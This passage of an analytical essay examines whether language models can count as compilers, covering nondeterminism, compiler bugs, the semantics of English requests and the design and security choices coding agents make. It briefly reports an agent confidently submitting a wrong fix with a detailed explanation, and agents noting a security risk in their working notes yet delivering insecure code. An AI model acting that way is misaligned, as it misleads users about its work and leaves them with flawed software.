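The results also depended on how familiar the task was. Similarity remained highest on old exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, which were probably in the models' training data. For 22 open-ended tasks that Paleyes and colleagues wrote, even the unaltered request produced programs with a similarity of only 0.7, and changing 10% of the text reduced it to below 0.5. Requests for new software are probably more like these tasks than the LeetCode exercises.

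Sensitivity to wording isn't a fault in itself. Changing `<` to `<=` can change everything a C program does, but the definition of C tells the programmer that this edit matters and that renaming a variable throughout should not. Paleyes and colleagues acknowledge that code can differ in form without differing in behaviour. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 gave six different texts in 50 runs of one prompt at temperature 0, but attributes the differences to variable names, spacing and the wording of comments.

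Programs that look alike can also behave differently. *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generated five programs per prompt with each of three small models and compared how often small patterns occurred in their syntax trees. The Python programs scored at least 0.94 out of 1 on this measure, so they were very similar in structure. Yet one of the models solved 37% of the tasks with a single program and 52% with at least one of five. On at least about a seventh of the tasks, then, some of its programs passed the tests and others failed. The paper also cites an early ChatGPT study from 2023 in which 75.8% of one set of tasks had no identical test outputs across runs, though that figure is now only of historical interest.

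*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman et al., 2026) investigates whether different programs also fail in different ways. The researchers gave twelve models 224 contest problems and collected five programs for each combination of model, programming language and prompt style. In C++, programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models. Programs from the same model also failed the same tests more often. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs, and 209 of them came from four of the twelve models.

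If the failures were independent, a majority vote among several programs would remove many of them. Nogueira and colleagues first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Among the rest, a vote of five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. This counts against Dash's plan to have agents write redundant versions. It also suggests that the usual comparison of models to dice is incomplete, because a model can vary its code from run to run and still repeat the same mistake.

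### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar calls the objection "not even wrong". His comparison was about abstraction and did not imply that models share every property of compilers. He also argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and can do the same with language models by writing clear specifications, testing the code and feeding the results back. He adds that computing is already full of unpredictable processes.

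Two of his examples show why programmers tolerate such processes. A garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs, may run at almost any moment. A just-in-time compiler, which translates a program while it runs, may translate the same function differently on different days. In both cases, the unpredictable part has to stay within the limits that the language definition sets on the program's output. Updates to software libraries, another of his examples, have no such limits. They sometimes break programs, so careful programmers specify which version they want.

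Tests can constrain generated code, but only in what they check. Trail of Bits describes a developer who ran Vendetect, its tool for detecting copied code, and saw it crash. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrongly blamed a function that calls itself, rewrote it, and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The change stopped the crash but also left the tool with no output. The actual cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. A feedback loop that checked only for crashes would have accepted the rewritten function, but Vendetect's own tests failed. Haldar's method worked here because someone had already written down what the tool should produce.

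### Two imaginary translators

Two hypothetical cases can distinguish determinism from compilation. Both use C as the source language so that the vagueness of English doesn't affect the comparison.

The first is a model on a perfectly deterministic server. Whenever it receives `times2`, a C function that doubles a number, it returns a Python function that triples it. Anyone can reproduce the result to the last bit, but it is always wrong, so determinism is not enough for compilation. Qin and colleagues make a similar point about their own definition of deterministic inference, which a system can satisfy while producing the wrong numbers. Consistent failure also happens in practice. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests how well coding agents improve existing code without changing what it does, one combination of agent and model scored exactly 0.0 in all five runs.

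The second translator tosses coins. Given the C program that adds `f()` and `g()`, whose order the standard leaves open, it produces code that prints "fg" after heads and "gf" after tails. It also picks registers at random. A verified validator then checks the code before release. Two runs will seldom give the same machine code, and sometimes the compiled programs will even print different things, but every one of them is a correct translation. It may seem that Leroy's notation rules this out, since Comp(S) is a function and a function has one result for each input. But one can treat the coin tosses as a second input, r, and state the guarantee for all of them:

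∀S, r, C, Comp(S, r) = OK(C) ⇒ S ≈ C

This is the guarantee of a verified compiler, extended to every possible run of tosses. So determinism is not necessary for compilation either.

Determinism is still useful. Programmers can fix a bug more easily when they can reproduce it, and testing one copy of a program gives little evidence about another copy that may be different. But a team that keeps the generated code, as it would keep handwritten code, gets most of these benefits from any model. Nondeterminism is a greater problem for people who discard the code and regenerate it from the request.

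### Compilers have bugs too

The objection might be stronger if it rested on reliability, since programmers rarely need to suspect their compiler. Still, compilers are less reliable than their reputation suggests. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of gcc, which came with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out as greater.

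Yang and colleagues also ran a million random programs through successive versions of gcc and LLVM, another widely used compiler system. LLVM's rate of wrong code ranged from about 7.5% in its worst version to 0.0002% in its best. Random programs are much odder than the ones people write, so ordinary users would have met far fewer errors. Even so, nobody concluded that the worst version was not a compiler. Newer testing tools still find bugs in gcc and LLVM. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 from a 72-hour campaign, and *GapForge* (2026) found eight crashes and four mistranslations in recent versions.

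CompCert, the verified compiler, did much better. Yang and colleagues found several errors in its unproved front end, and two more caused by a missing size limit in its formal definition of one assembly language. After the developers extended the proof to more of the front end, six processor-years of testing found no case in which the version then under development generated wrong code.

Csmith can find bugs in this way only because each of its programs has a single meaning. To ensure this, Yang and colleagues had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and make the output independent of 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. If two compilers then give different results, at least one is wrong, and the majority result among three or more usually shows which. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, whereas the models in Nogueira and colleagues' study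 often failed together. That study also needed problems with one correct answer, and left out six that allowed several. If two models respond to "Build me an online shop" with different shops, the difference doesn't show that either has made a mistake.

### Whether anyone can repair the fault

Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, accepts that gcc, clang and the other major compilers have bugs and that hardly anyone uses a verified one. The difference, for Eline, is that a compiler's developers can respond to a bug report by finding the faulty lines, correcting them and adding a regression test, which checks for the same fault each time the compiler changes. Eline argues that nobody can find the weights that caused a language model's mistake, and that nobody could adjust them even if they were found. Researchers who study the inner workings of models are trying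 to do this but, in Eline's view, had not succeeded as of February 2026.

The Csmith campaign largely supports the claim about compilers. The LLVM developers fixed many of the reported bugs within hours and most within a week. But the makers of commercial compilers responded coolly to Yang and colleagues, so whether bugs get fixed depends on the people as well as the code, as Eline also emphasises. Yang and colleagues also found hundreds of bugs in compilers that already had large collections of regression tests, and concluded that fixed collections are not enough.

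Users of language models have three partial substitutes. The simplest is to change the prompt or give the agent a standing instruction. This often corrects the current program, much as a C programmer may avoid a compiler bug by switching off optimisation for one file. But it leaves the model unchanged for everyone else, and the new wording may affect other results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites tests in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning shifted accuracy by a median of 7.5 percentage points. A compiler developer can usually work out which programs a one-line correction will affect, but nobody can do that for a new sentence in a prompt.

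Tests are a closer equivalent. A regression test works as well for a generated program as for a handwritten one, and it fails if an agent reintroduces the fault. Testing the model itself this way is harder because one success proves little. The strongest model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 49.1% in all five. If a fault appears in one run out of a hundred, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in ten runs. Deterministic inference would make a success repeatable for that exact prompt, but not for someone else's wording of the same request.

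Retraining changes the model and can make a whole class of mistakes rarer. But it adjusts a vast number of weights together, so the model's makers must measure afterwards what else has changed, and users have to wait for them to do it. Prompts, tests and retraining can together make generated software steadily more dependable, but they do not yet let anyone remove one known fault from the translator without changing the rest.

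This difference is real and is a good reason to trust gcc more than a model, but it is a poor way to define a compiler. If the developers of a C compiler lost its source code, they could no longer repair it, but it would still be a compiler. A validator would also make repair less urgent, because it would stop the faulty code from reaching anyone.

Validators and regression tests both need a correct answer to check against. The definition of C gives one for the comparison that gcc got wrong. When a program is generated from English, the person who writes the test has to supply the answer, and may be deciding something the request didn't specify.

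## Does English have a meaning that generated code could preserve?

If an English request had a meaning independent of the model's interpretation and the requester's intent, the person testing the generated program would not have to supply the right answer. The best-known argument that English is a poor language for instructing machines was made about four decades before the machines that now accept English instructions.

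### Dijkstra's argument

*On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1978) responds to people who blamed the difficulty of programming on the computer, because it carries out instructions even when they contain obvious mistakes. They wanted a more sensible machine that would take instructions in Dutch or English and do more of the work itself. Dijkstra granted that high-level languages had helped, since many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. But programmers still had to use a formal symbolism, and use it carefully. Switching to their native language would make programming easier only if the symbolism was the source of the difficulty, which Dijkstra doubted for two reasons.

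One reason is that communicating across any interface takes work, in addition to the work the interface divides between the two sides. Changing the interface can therefore leave both sides with more to do. Even if machines took on the enormous task of understanding a natural language such as Dutch, people would not necessarily have less to do.

The other reason is that anyone who manipulates a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and these exclude a great deal of nonsense. Dijkstra concludes that the "naturalness" of a native tongue comes down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". For example, the request "List the newest orders first, sorted by price" reads smoothly, but the newest order may not be the cheapest. C's standard sorting routine needs a comparison function that receives two orders and returns which comes first, so anyone writing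 that function runs into the conflict at once.

Dijkstra supports this with a short history of mathematics. He argues that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, that Islamic algebra died when it went back to a rhetorical style, and that modern science had to wait for the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Historians might qualify this account. Even if it is right, its examples are about people reasoning for themselves, so they show that symbols help people think, not that machines need symbols in their instructions.

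The part of the essay about what machines can do is out of date. Dijkstra suspected that machines programmable in a native tongue would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". Such machines now exist, and they often catch clerical errors that a C compiler would translate as written. However, they mostly work by writing Python or C, so they still rely on the formal languages that Dijkstra was defending.

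The argument about interfaces has fared better. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of users, finding that natural language may spare people the syntax of a programming language but require them to learn which subset of English gets good results. One participant called this learning to play by the model's rules. Better models should require less of it, and for the many people who could not program at all before, the new interface has clearly been worth the effort. Dijkstra was right that a change of interface can add work, but too pessimistic about how often people would gain from this one.

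Better models cannot change the text of the request, so if "newest first, sorted by price" does not determine an order, even a perfect reader can only ask or guess. This leaves open whether English is like this by nature or only when people write carelessly. The logician Richard Montague had already taken a much more favorable view of English.

### English with a formal semantics

In *Universal grammar* (1970), Montague saw "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians" and thought that a single mathematical theory could cover the grammar and meaning of both. In this theory, the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011), the meaning of "walk" is the set of individuals who walk, the meaning of "sing"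 is the set of those who sing, and the meaning of "walk and sing" is the overlap of the two sets. "John walks and sings" is true if John is in the overlap. Everyone in the overlap is also in the set of walkers, so the sentence entails "John walks". A formal semantics of C builds up the meaning of `f() + g()` from its parts in much the same way.

This approach can handle ambiguity. "Every man loves a woman" can mean that all men love the same woman or that each loves some woman or other. Montague constructs the sentence in two ways, each with its own meaning, so the theory yields a definite list of readings. But a program that matches one of those readings can still be wrong. When C leaves the order of f and g open, it permits both orders, and the programmer has no grounds for complaint about either. "Every customer gets a discount code" might mean one code for everybody or a separate code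 for each customer, but the shop owner who wrote it meant only one of these. An owner who wanted separate codes will complain about a shared one that customers can post online.

Controlled natural languages remove such choices by rule. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) describes 100 of them based on English, the earliest from 1930. Each is deliberately constructed, with restricted vocabulary, grammar or meanings, but English speakers can still largely understand it. Kuhn grades languages by precision, which is how far a reader can get the meaning from the text without context. English is in the lowest of five classes and propositional logic in the highest. Kuhn's statement that nobody had a complete solution in sight for interpreting English automatically is now badly out of date, but the grading still holds because a text that needs context needs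 it whether the reader is a person or a model.

One of these languages, Attempto Controlled English (ACE), gives every sentence exactly one meaning. Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* uses the example "A customer enters a card with a code". In ordinary English, the code could be on the card or be something the customer uses to enter it. In ACE, a phrase like "with a code" always modifies the verb, so the code has to do with the entering. To say that the code is on the card, an author can write "a card that carries a code". "Every man loves a woman" would also have just one reading in ACE, that each man loves some woman, not necessarily the same one, because the word that comes first takes the wider scope. If a program translated these sentences differently, anyone could use the rules to show that it had a bug. So a language that looks like English can be a source language in the full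 technical sense.

Another example is Inform 7, a system for writing text adventures in a subset of English. In the *IF Theory Reader*, its designer, Graham Nelson (2006), gives "A billiards table is in the Gazebo. On it is a trophy cup" as an example of working source code. From these two sentences and a few others, Inform builds a small world that a player can explore. Nelson rejects the charge that natural language is imprecise, because people use it for standards documents, scientific papers and medical prescriptions. Inform turns its source text into predicate logic about rooms, objects and actors, according to *Linguine* (2025), which introduces a more general English-like language with a formal semantics.

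These languages are harder to write than to read, because their rules don't always match an English speaker's intuitions. In ACE, "A cat is an animal" means only that at least one cat is an animal. Nelson gives a similar example, the question "has the President been ill before?" It could be about the past health of the current President, or about whether any President has been ill while in office. Nelson finds the first reading more natural, but answering that would require a medical history of everyone who might one day become President, so Inform's rules adopt the second. The meaning is as settled as anything in C, though it may surprise the author. Dijkstra guessed that if people could instruct computers only in their native tongue, they might need a few thousand years to develop a sufficiently well-defined formal system. Nelson's project, which could draw on decades of work on formal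 languages, took about four years to reach a public test version.

### What a formal semantics leaves to context

Even a complete formal semantics of English would need information that is not in the text. In Montague's theory, the meaning of an expression is a function that takes the context of use as an input, because "I am hungry" is true or false depending on who says it. If "I" and "thou" are the only context-dependent words in a language, the context can be just the speaker and the person addressed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treating context as a fixed, finite list of such facts has become quite standard. But later accounts of what speakers take for granted, and of statements used for something other than stating a fact, required much more, including models of how the people in a conversation see things. "I need an online shop" is used this way when someone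 types it to a coding agent as a request.

Montague also takes the meanings of individual words as given and is concerned with how they combine. An interpretation can assign any suitable set of things to the word "shop". The sentence "There is an online shop that sells books" implies that there is an online shop, but grammar and logic don't determine whether the shop must give refunds.

Controlled languages have the same limit. If an ACE text contains "John goes to the bank" without having mentioned a bank before, the rules treat "the bank" as something new. This determines how many banks the text is about, but not which one John goes to. Nelson designed Inform on the principle that the author should supply knowledge of the world, partly because a text is easier to understand on its own when less is left unstated. Without that knowledge, Inform misread a sentence someone wrote during testing,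 "The life support unit fits the egg". It parsed "support" as the verb and created two objects, called "life" and "unit fits the egg".

A language model would be unlikely to make that mistake, because it has learned a lot about life support units and shops. That knowledge lets it work with ordinary English, which Inform cannot do. But when a model uses that knowledge to fill a gap in a request, the request alone no longer determines whether the result is right.

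### Indifference and expectation

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two reasons people leave things out of requests. Under "indifferent underspecification", the speaker accepts any of several outcomes. Under "pragmatic underspecification", the speaker has a preference and expects the listener to infer it from context. A wrong guess is a failure only in the second case. In the example imagined by Marcondes and colleagues, someone requesting a conference website probably doesn't care which server is used, but expects the e-mail to name the right conference and not to insult anybody, and wouldn't think to write this down.

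Formal languages also leave details open, but C's definition specifies which ones the compiler may choose. An English request can omit both the server and the e-mail without indicating which of them, if either, is left to the model.

Wagner and colleagues also define the set of acceptable outputs. Let M be the set of all possible outputs, such as all programs. A constraint c is a test that gives 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails. C_exp is the set of constraints that the request states, and C_imp is the set that the requester intends but does not state. The acceptable outputs are then:

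{ y ∈ M : c(y) = 1 for every c in C_exp ∪ C_imp }

An output y is acceptable if it satisfies every stated constraint and every unstated one. This would determine which translations are faithful, as a compiler's semantics must, but it depends on the unstated constraints, C_imp, which are by definition not in the text. Suppose two people type "Add a button that deletes a record". One is making a shopping list for a family, where anyone may delete anything. The other is making a patient register for a clinic, where a receptionist must not be able to erase a diagnosis. The same stated constraints apply to both programs, but the sets of acceptable programs differ. Semantic preservation needs a source text that determines its own behaviours, which the request alone does not do in this case.

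In some cases, the set does not exist before the translation. Wagner and colleagues count "latent preferences", which people discover only when they see a result they dislike, as a form of pragmatic underspecification. They also include delegation, where the speaker trusts the listener's judgement within limits, as when a manager tells an engineer to "handle the deployment". The correct output then depends partly on what the listener thinks best, so the translator's own judgement would be part of the standard for its output.

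A defender of English might reply that the context should count as part of the source. Montague's theory already takes context as an input, and C programs depend on it too, since the size of `long` varies between processors. A coding agent can often see the clinic's existing code, from which a careful reader could work out who may delete what. This reply has some force, and it explains why a short request may be adequate in one project and hopeless in another. But the C standard identifies the facts that may vary, and each compiler's manual gives their values. Nobody has such a list for the clinic. The relevant fact might be in the code, in a privacy law, in last month's e-mails or known only to the senior doctor, and people can reasonably disagree about which of these the agent should have considered.

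### The cost of being exact

Wagner and colleagues also try to prove that English is never shorter than a formal language once a task requires enough exactness. Let Y be the output that the requester envisions, and H(Y) its entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify Y among all possible outputs. The specificity of a task, σ, is the least information about Y that the generated output must contain to be acceptable with high probability. It ranges from 0, when any output is acceptable, to H(Y), when only Y is. Because English has to cover every subject, describing outputs of one particular kind takes extra bits, which they call the translation gap, Δ. They conclude that an English description needs at least σ + Δ bits. A description in a formal language avoids the gap but must always specify Y completely, which takes H(Y) + R bits, where R is the redundancy of the language. English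 can therefore be shorter only when σ is below the threshold σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ.

The lower bound fails when any output is acceptable. In that case σ is 0 and the requester can send an empty request, yet the bound requires at least Δ bits. Suppose that H(Y) is 10, R is 2 and Δ is 15. The threshold is then −3, so the theorem would imply that a formal description of 12 bits is no longer than an empty request. The error seems to be that the proof adds the whole translation gap, which is the extra length needed to describe Y completely, to descriptions that convey only part of Y, or nothing. The problem disappears when only Y itself is acceptable, and a formal description is then shorter as long as its redundancy is smaller than the gap. That is plausible, but it leaves open how exact a task must be before a formal description is shorter than an English one.

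Wagner and colleagues also cite evidence from Midjourney, which makes pictures from descriptions. As people keep trying to get the picture they want, they write longer prompts and increasingly use words such as "4k" and "trending", which improve the results whatever those words normally mean. This fits the idea that being exact in English takes many words, and also Dijkstra's warning about added work. But even a sound theorem about length would not show that English lacks a definite meaning, since a text can be long because its writer is trying to make its meaning definite, as in a legal contract.

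### Compilers older than their definitions

The case against English has so far rested on a comparison with languages that have a formal semantics, but most programming languages had compilers before they had one. IBM's customers were compiling FORTRAN in 1957, years before computer scientists worked out how to define a programming language's meaning formally. Memarian, Gomes and Sewell (2018), in *Cerberus, and the Memory Object Semantics for ISO and De Facto C*, date C to 1972 and its first standard to about 1990, so programmers compiled C for well over a decade without even an official prose definition. A formal treatment took longer still. Hathhorn, Ellison and Rosu (2015) nearly doubled the size of an existing formal semantics of C by extending it to capture undefined behaviour. They presented the result as the most complete treatment so far, with a tool that could detect examples of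 all 77 categories of undefined behaviour in the core language.

The C standard is itself written in English prose. Memarian (2023), in *The Cerberus C semantics*, calls its imprecision "an inevitable result of being written in prose". Nobody can run the standard to compute what a small test program may do. *Into the depths of C* explains that people who disagree about whether an oddity in a compiler is a bug have to interpret the text, and sometimes they reach no conclusion. It also reports a survey of C experts about pointers and memory, which found consensus on some questions and conflict on others.

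Even the definition of undefined behaviour is disputed. The 1989 standard describes it as behaviour "for which the Standard imposes no requirements". Compiler writers generally take this as permission to do anything. The blog post *undefined behavior in c is a reading error* (2021) argues that the sentence only names a class of behaviour, and that the standard committee's own commentary described more modest aims, such as excusing compilers from catching errors that are hard to diagnose. The verdict that three language models translated C's `increment` function correctly depends on the compiler writers' reading, so a disagreement about one English sentence can change what counts as a mistranslation of C.

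Compilation therefore cannot require a formal semantics, because people compiled programs for decades without one. A mathematical proof of correctness does require one, but most compilers have no such proof. Early compilers did have a public and settled standard for calling an output a mistranslation. "Public" means that people could apply it without asking the program's author, and "settled" means that competent people nearly always got the same answer. In 1975, every C programmer would have called it a bug if the compiled `times2` had tripled its input. They knew this from manuals and common practice. The written standard later made the agreement more explicit, and Memarian and colleagues describe such standards as "contracts between compiler writers and programmers".

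If a standard in English prose can govern C compilers, then English can meet this lower requirement and carry a settled meaning, as Nelson argued. But the C standard defines the language once for all C programs, so every C programmer benefits when the committee clarifies a doubtful sentence. Each request to a coding agent is a new English text that no committee will clarify. Experts on C argue about unusual uses of pointers, which most programmers can avoid, while two readers of the clinic's request may disagree about something as ordinary as who can delete a record.

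Any behaviour that the C standard does not define counts as undefined behaviour, but English has no rule for interpreting what a request leaves out. The requester may not care about a missing detail, or may have thought it too obvious to mention.

English requests do partly determine which programs are correct. "Print a prime number" rules out 12 for every reader, because "prime" has an exact mathematical definition. "Sort these names alphabetically" is nearly as clear, though it doesn't specify where to put names like O'Brien or Åström. The more a request relies on terms that have an exact meaning elsewhere, the more a stranger could judge the result from the text alone. For most requests, though, the stranger could identify only some of the bad programs. If a clinic asks for "a button that deletes a record", a stranger could tell that a button that does nothing is wrong. They couldn't tell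 from the text that the clinic would also reject a button that lets the receptionist erase a diagnosis, because that button does what the text asks.

People could close this gap by agreeing to read requests as literally as C programs. A request would then permit everything it did not exclude, and the requester would be responsible for anything they failed to specify. English would become a very permissive source language, and translating it correctly would be easy. A model could respond to "Build me an online shop" with a shop in which any visitor can change the prices, and the owner would have no grounds for complaint. Hardly anyone would want a coding agent that worked this way, because its main attraction is that it fills in sensible details the request left out.

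## Who fixes the design decisions that a request leaves open?

When a request leaves out details, many programs that behave differently can satisfy it, and something has to select one of them. This would be true even if a language model never made things up and every program it wrote was a working, sensible version of what someone had asked for. People often reject the comparison with compilers because language models make things up. That objection weakens as the models improve, but the need to choose a program remains.

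C programmers gave up control over details such as registers, but not over what the program does. People who program by request also give up some control over its behavior, and they may not notice because the code they get back works. If they had written it by hand, they would have run into many of the choices. Writing by hand doesn't reveal every choice, since a C programmer can leave a failed payment unhandled as easily as a model can, but nobody can write a cancellation deadline into a program without picking a date.

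Latent preferences, such as those of someone who has never thought about time zones, would be a problem even if we defined "never makes a mistake" more strictly, to mean that the model always picks the program the requester wanted.

### Two ways to cancel a booking

Suppose the owner of some rehearsal rooms asks a coding agent to "let customers cancel a booking and get a refund". This request leaves at least eight design decisions open, and two reasonable programs could differ on all of them.

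| Decision | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | End of the day before the booking | End of the third day before |
| Amount | Full price | Price less a 10% fee |
| Who may cancel | The customer who booked, after logging in | Anyone with the link in the confirmation e-mail |
| Time zone | The room's | The customer's |
| Repeated clicks | A second click shows the first confirmation again | A second click shows "already cancelled" |
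| Records | Keeps the booking, marked as cancelled | Deletes the booking and keeps the payment record |
| Failed refund | The booking stands until the refund goes through | The booking ends at once and staff pay by hand |
| Notices | E-mails the customer | E-mails the customer and the owner |

Both programs let customers cancel for a refund, but a customer who cancels the day before gets the full price back from program A and nothing from program B. Even if both programs used program A's deadline, the time zone would still matter. At 6 p.m. on Friday in London it is already Saturday in Tokyo, so a Londoner cancelling a Tokyo room booked for Saturday is too late in Tokyo time but has six hours left in London time.

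Eight independent decisions with two options each would give 2⁸, or 256, different programs, and most of these decisions have more than two options. Even a model that matched the owner's wishes on each decision 90% of the time, independently, would get all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

Any competent programmer would fill some of the gaps the same way. No owner wants a double click to pay the refund twice, even though the request doesn't forbid it. The size of the cancellation fee is different, because a programmer can't work out from knowledge of software what this owner wants to charge.

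### Who or what can settle a decision

The owner can settle a decision by stating it, for instance by adding "until the day before, at full price" to the request, or by accepting what the agent produced. Acceptance means little when the decision isn't visible. Anyone who tries the new button will see the refund amount, but not what happens when the payment company's server is down.

If the owner does neither, the answer may come from the model's training data, where booking systems tend to do it one way. It may also come from the vendor, through further training (fine-tuning) or the standing instructions placed before every request (the system prompt). The existing codebase can also supply the answer. If the business already marks old orders as cancelled instead of deleting them, an agent that reads this code will probably treat bookings the same way. Libraries and services have defaults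 too. If a payment service refunds the full price unless the code gives a smaller amount, code that gives no amount will issue full refunds. Finally, the answer may come from chance in how the model picks its tokens.

One can tell these sources apart by changing one thing at a time. Repeating the request with identical files shows how much the decisions vary by chance. If the deadline stays the same in every run, one can swap the codebase, then the framework or payment service, and then the agent product while keeping the model. If the deadline changes after a swap, it probably depends on what was swapped. Training data and fine-tuning are the hardest to separate, because outsiders usually have only the finished model. Library defaults are easier to spot, because the program behaves in a definite way even though the generated code doesn't specify that behavior.

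Asking a model which tools it would choose is a poor way to find out which ones it will use. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models to rank the best tools for various projects, then to write the initial code. The rankings only weakly predicted the tools in the code. For projects that need high performance, such as a fast trading platform, the models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, though Python is a slow language for such work. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the mismatch is a good reason to inspect the code instead of the explanation.

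### Which tools agents pick

The booking request leaves open how to handle payment, and agents make that choice quite predictably. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 prompts such as "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?", none of which named a tool. The prompts covered 20 categories in four small starter projects, with three models and five wordings per question. Among answers with a clear choice, Stripe was the main pick in 64 of 70 about payments, and GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 about automated testing and release. In 12 categories, the agent often wrote its own solution instead of adopting an existing product.

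The agent's choices depended heavily on the project. For hosting, it always chose Vercel for the JavaScript websites and usually Railway for the Python project. It handled logins with a ready-made library in 91% of cases for one JavaScript framework, but wrote its own login code every time in Python. Rewording the question mattered less, and the agent's choice stayed the same about 76% of the time. In 136 responses, under 6% of the total, the agent asked a question instead of choosing.

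Ong concludes in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that training data has the biggest influence on which tools agents pick. The published system prompts extracted from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex name no frameworks and tell the agent to follow the project's existing conventions, but a new project has few. The picks also shift as developers' habits do. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, a newer database tool, in all 29 of its JavaScript cases and never chose Prisma, an older rival. Ong's conclusion is plausible, but the fact that the picks stay stable when requests are reworded shows only that wording is not the main cause. Fine-tuning could produce the same stability. Ong and Vikati also acknowledge that a tool may be chosen because it is better, not because it is more common in the training data.

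A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of training. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) put 60 questions about developers' tools to Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models, once in English and once in Chinese. In English, Western tools made up about 96% of the main picks from all three models. The answers changed in Chinese, although the technical requirement was the same. Differences between English and Chinese training text are an obvious explanation. Another possible explanation is that the language of a question is a clue to where the customers are. A human consultant might well recommend a different payment company to someone writing from Shanghai.

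Vendors can also steer the choice towards their own products. Amplifying (2026), Ong and Vikati's research group, reports that OpenAI's agent Dots builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default. Users can override such defaults for all later requests with one line naming a tool in a project instruction file such as CLAUDE.md. This helps only users who know there is a decision to make, because they still have to state it.

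### Security that nobody mentioned

Security decisions are easy to miss because an insecure program usually works perfectly for its owner. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026), Ong and Vikati had the two agents build the same web application in 12 sessions. Six prompts described features such as logins, file uploads and an administrator's page, but left many security choices open. None of the 12 applications limited repeated login attempts, and only three rejected a one-letter password. But all 12 avoided revealing which e-mail addresses had accounts, although nobody had asked for that either. So the agents add some unrequested protections, but the person making the request can't easily predict which ones.

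The same experiment separates several of the possible deciders:

- **The product.** Claude Code protected stored passwords with a method called bcrypt in every session, and Codex never did, although its methods were also acceptable.
- **The framework.** On 25 tests of requirements that the prompts did state, both agents passed more than 90% with the Python framework FastAPI but only about three quarters with Next.js, a JavaScript framework. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap to checks that FastAPI performs automatically.
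- **Chance.** With Next.js, Claude Code's score ranged from 60% to 92% over three runs of the same prompts.

Three runs per combination are enough to reveal a habit like choosing bcrypt, but not to measure the effect of chance precisely. A larger study suggests that chance can affect individual programs while barely changing the overall rate of faults. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open models solve programming-contest problems in C++ without guidance on security. When run, 9.3% of the models' programs triggered memory or arithmetic errors, compared with 2.6% of human solutions. Each model's rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points between rounds of generation, so the errors reflect the models' habits more than chance. The comparison with humans is less certain, because the contest had already accepted the human solutions, and a tool that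 analyses programs without running them flagged human code more often.

Agents do better where the right answer is the same for every application. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* describes an experiment in which the security company Tenzai gave five agents identical prompts for three applications. The agents avoided SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a form and has a standard defence, but they did badly on security controls that depend on what the application is for. In the booking example, they would probably handle a malicious entry in the name field correctly, but would be less likely to set the right rules for who may cancel whose booking. Agents have similar trouble with ordinary business rules. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), based on more than 15 applications that Columbia University researchers built with five agents,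 includes "business logic mismatch" among the most frequent and serious failures.

The flaws also reach the public. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions. They audited 200 that were live on the web and found at least one exploitable flaw in 182 of them. They traced 55.5% of the 1,186 flaws to "hidden security rules", which are requirements for a safe program that the user didn't state, such as checking permissions on the server. Only nine flaws came from an insecure instruction, such as one in a project file to hide a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a few places along the alphabet. These figures suggest that omissions cause far more flaws than bad instructions do, though Deng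 and colleagues had to infer the causes mostly from code and its history. They did not audit handwritten applications, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better.

To see what would have prevented the flaws, Deng and colleagues recreated 70 of the situations in which a flaw had arisen and ran an agent in each. With a short, non-expert prompt, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be "ready for production", without mentioning any particular rule, reduced this to 11.0%. So the model could often supply the missing protection, but did not do so by default. They ran each of eight set-ups three times per situation, and in 22% of cases the flaw appeared in some of the three identical runs but not others. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent mentioned the risk in its working notes but delivered the insecure code anyway.

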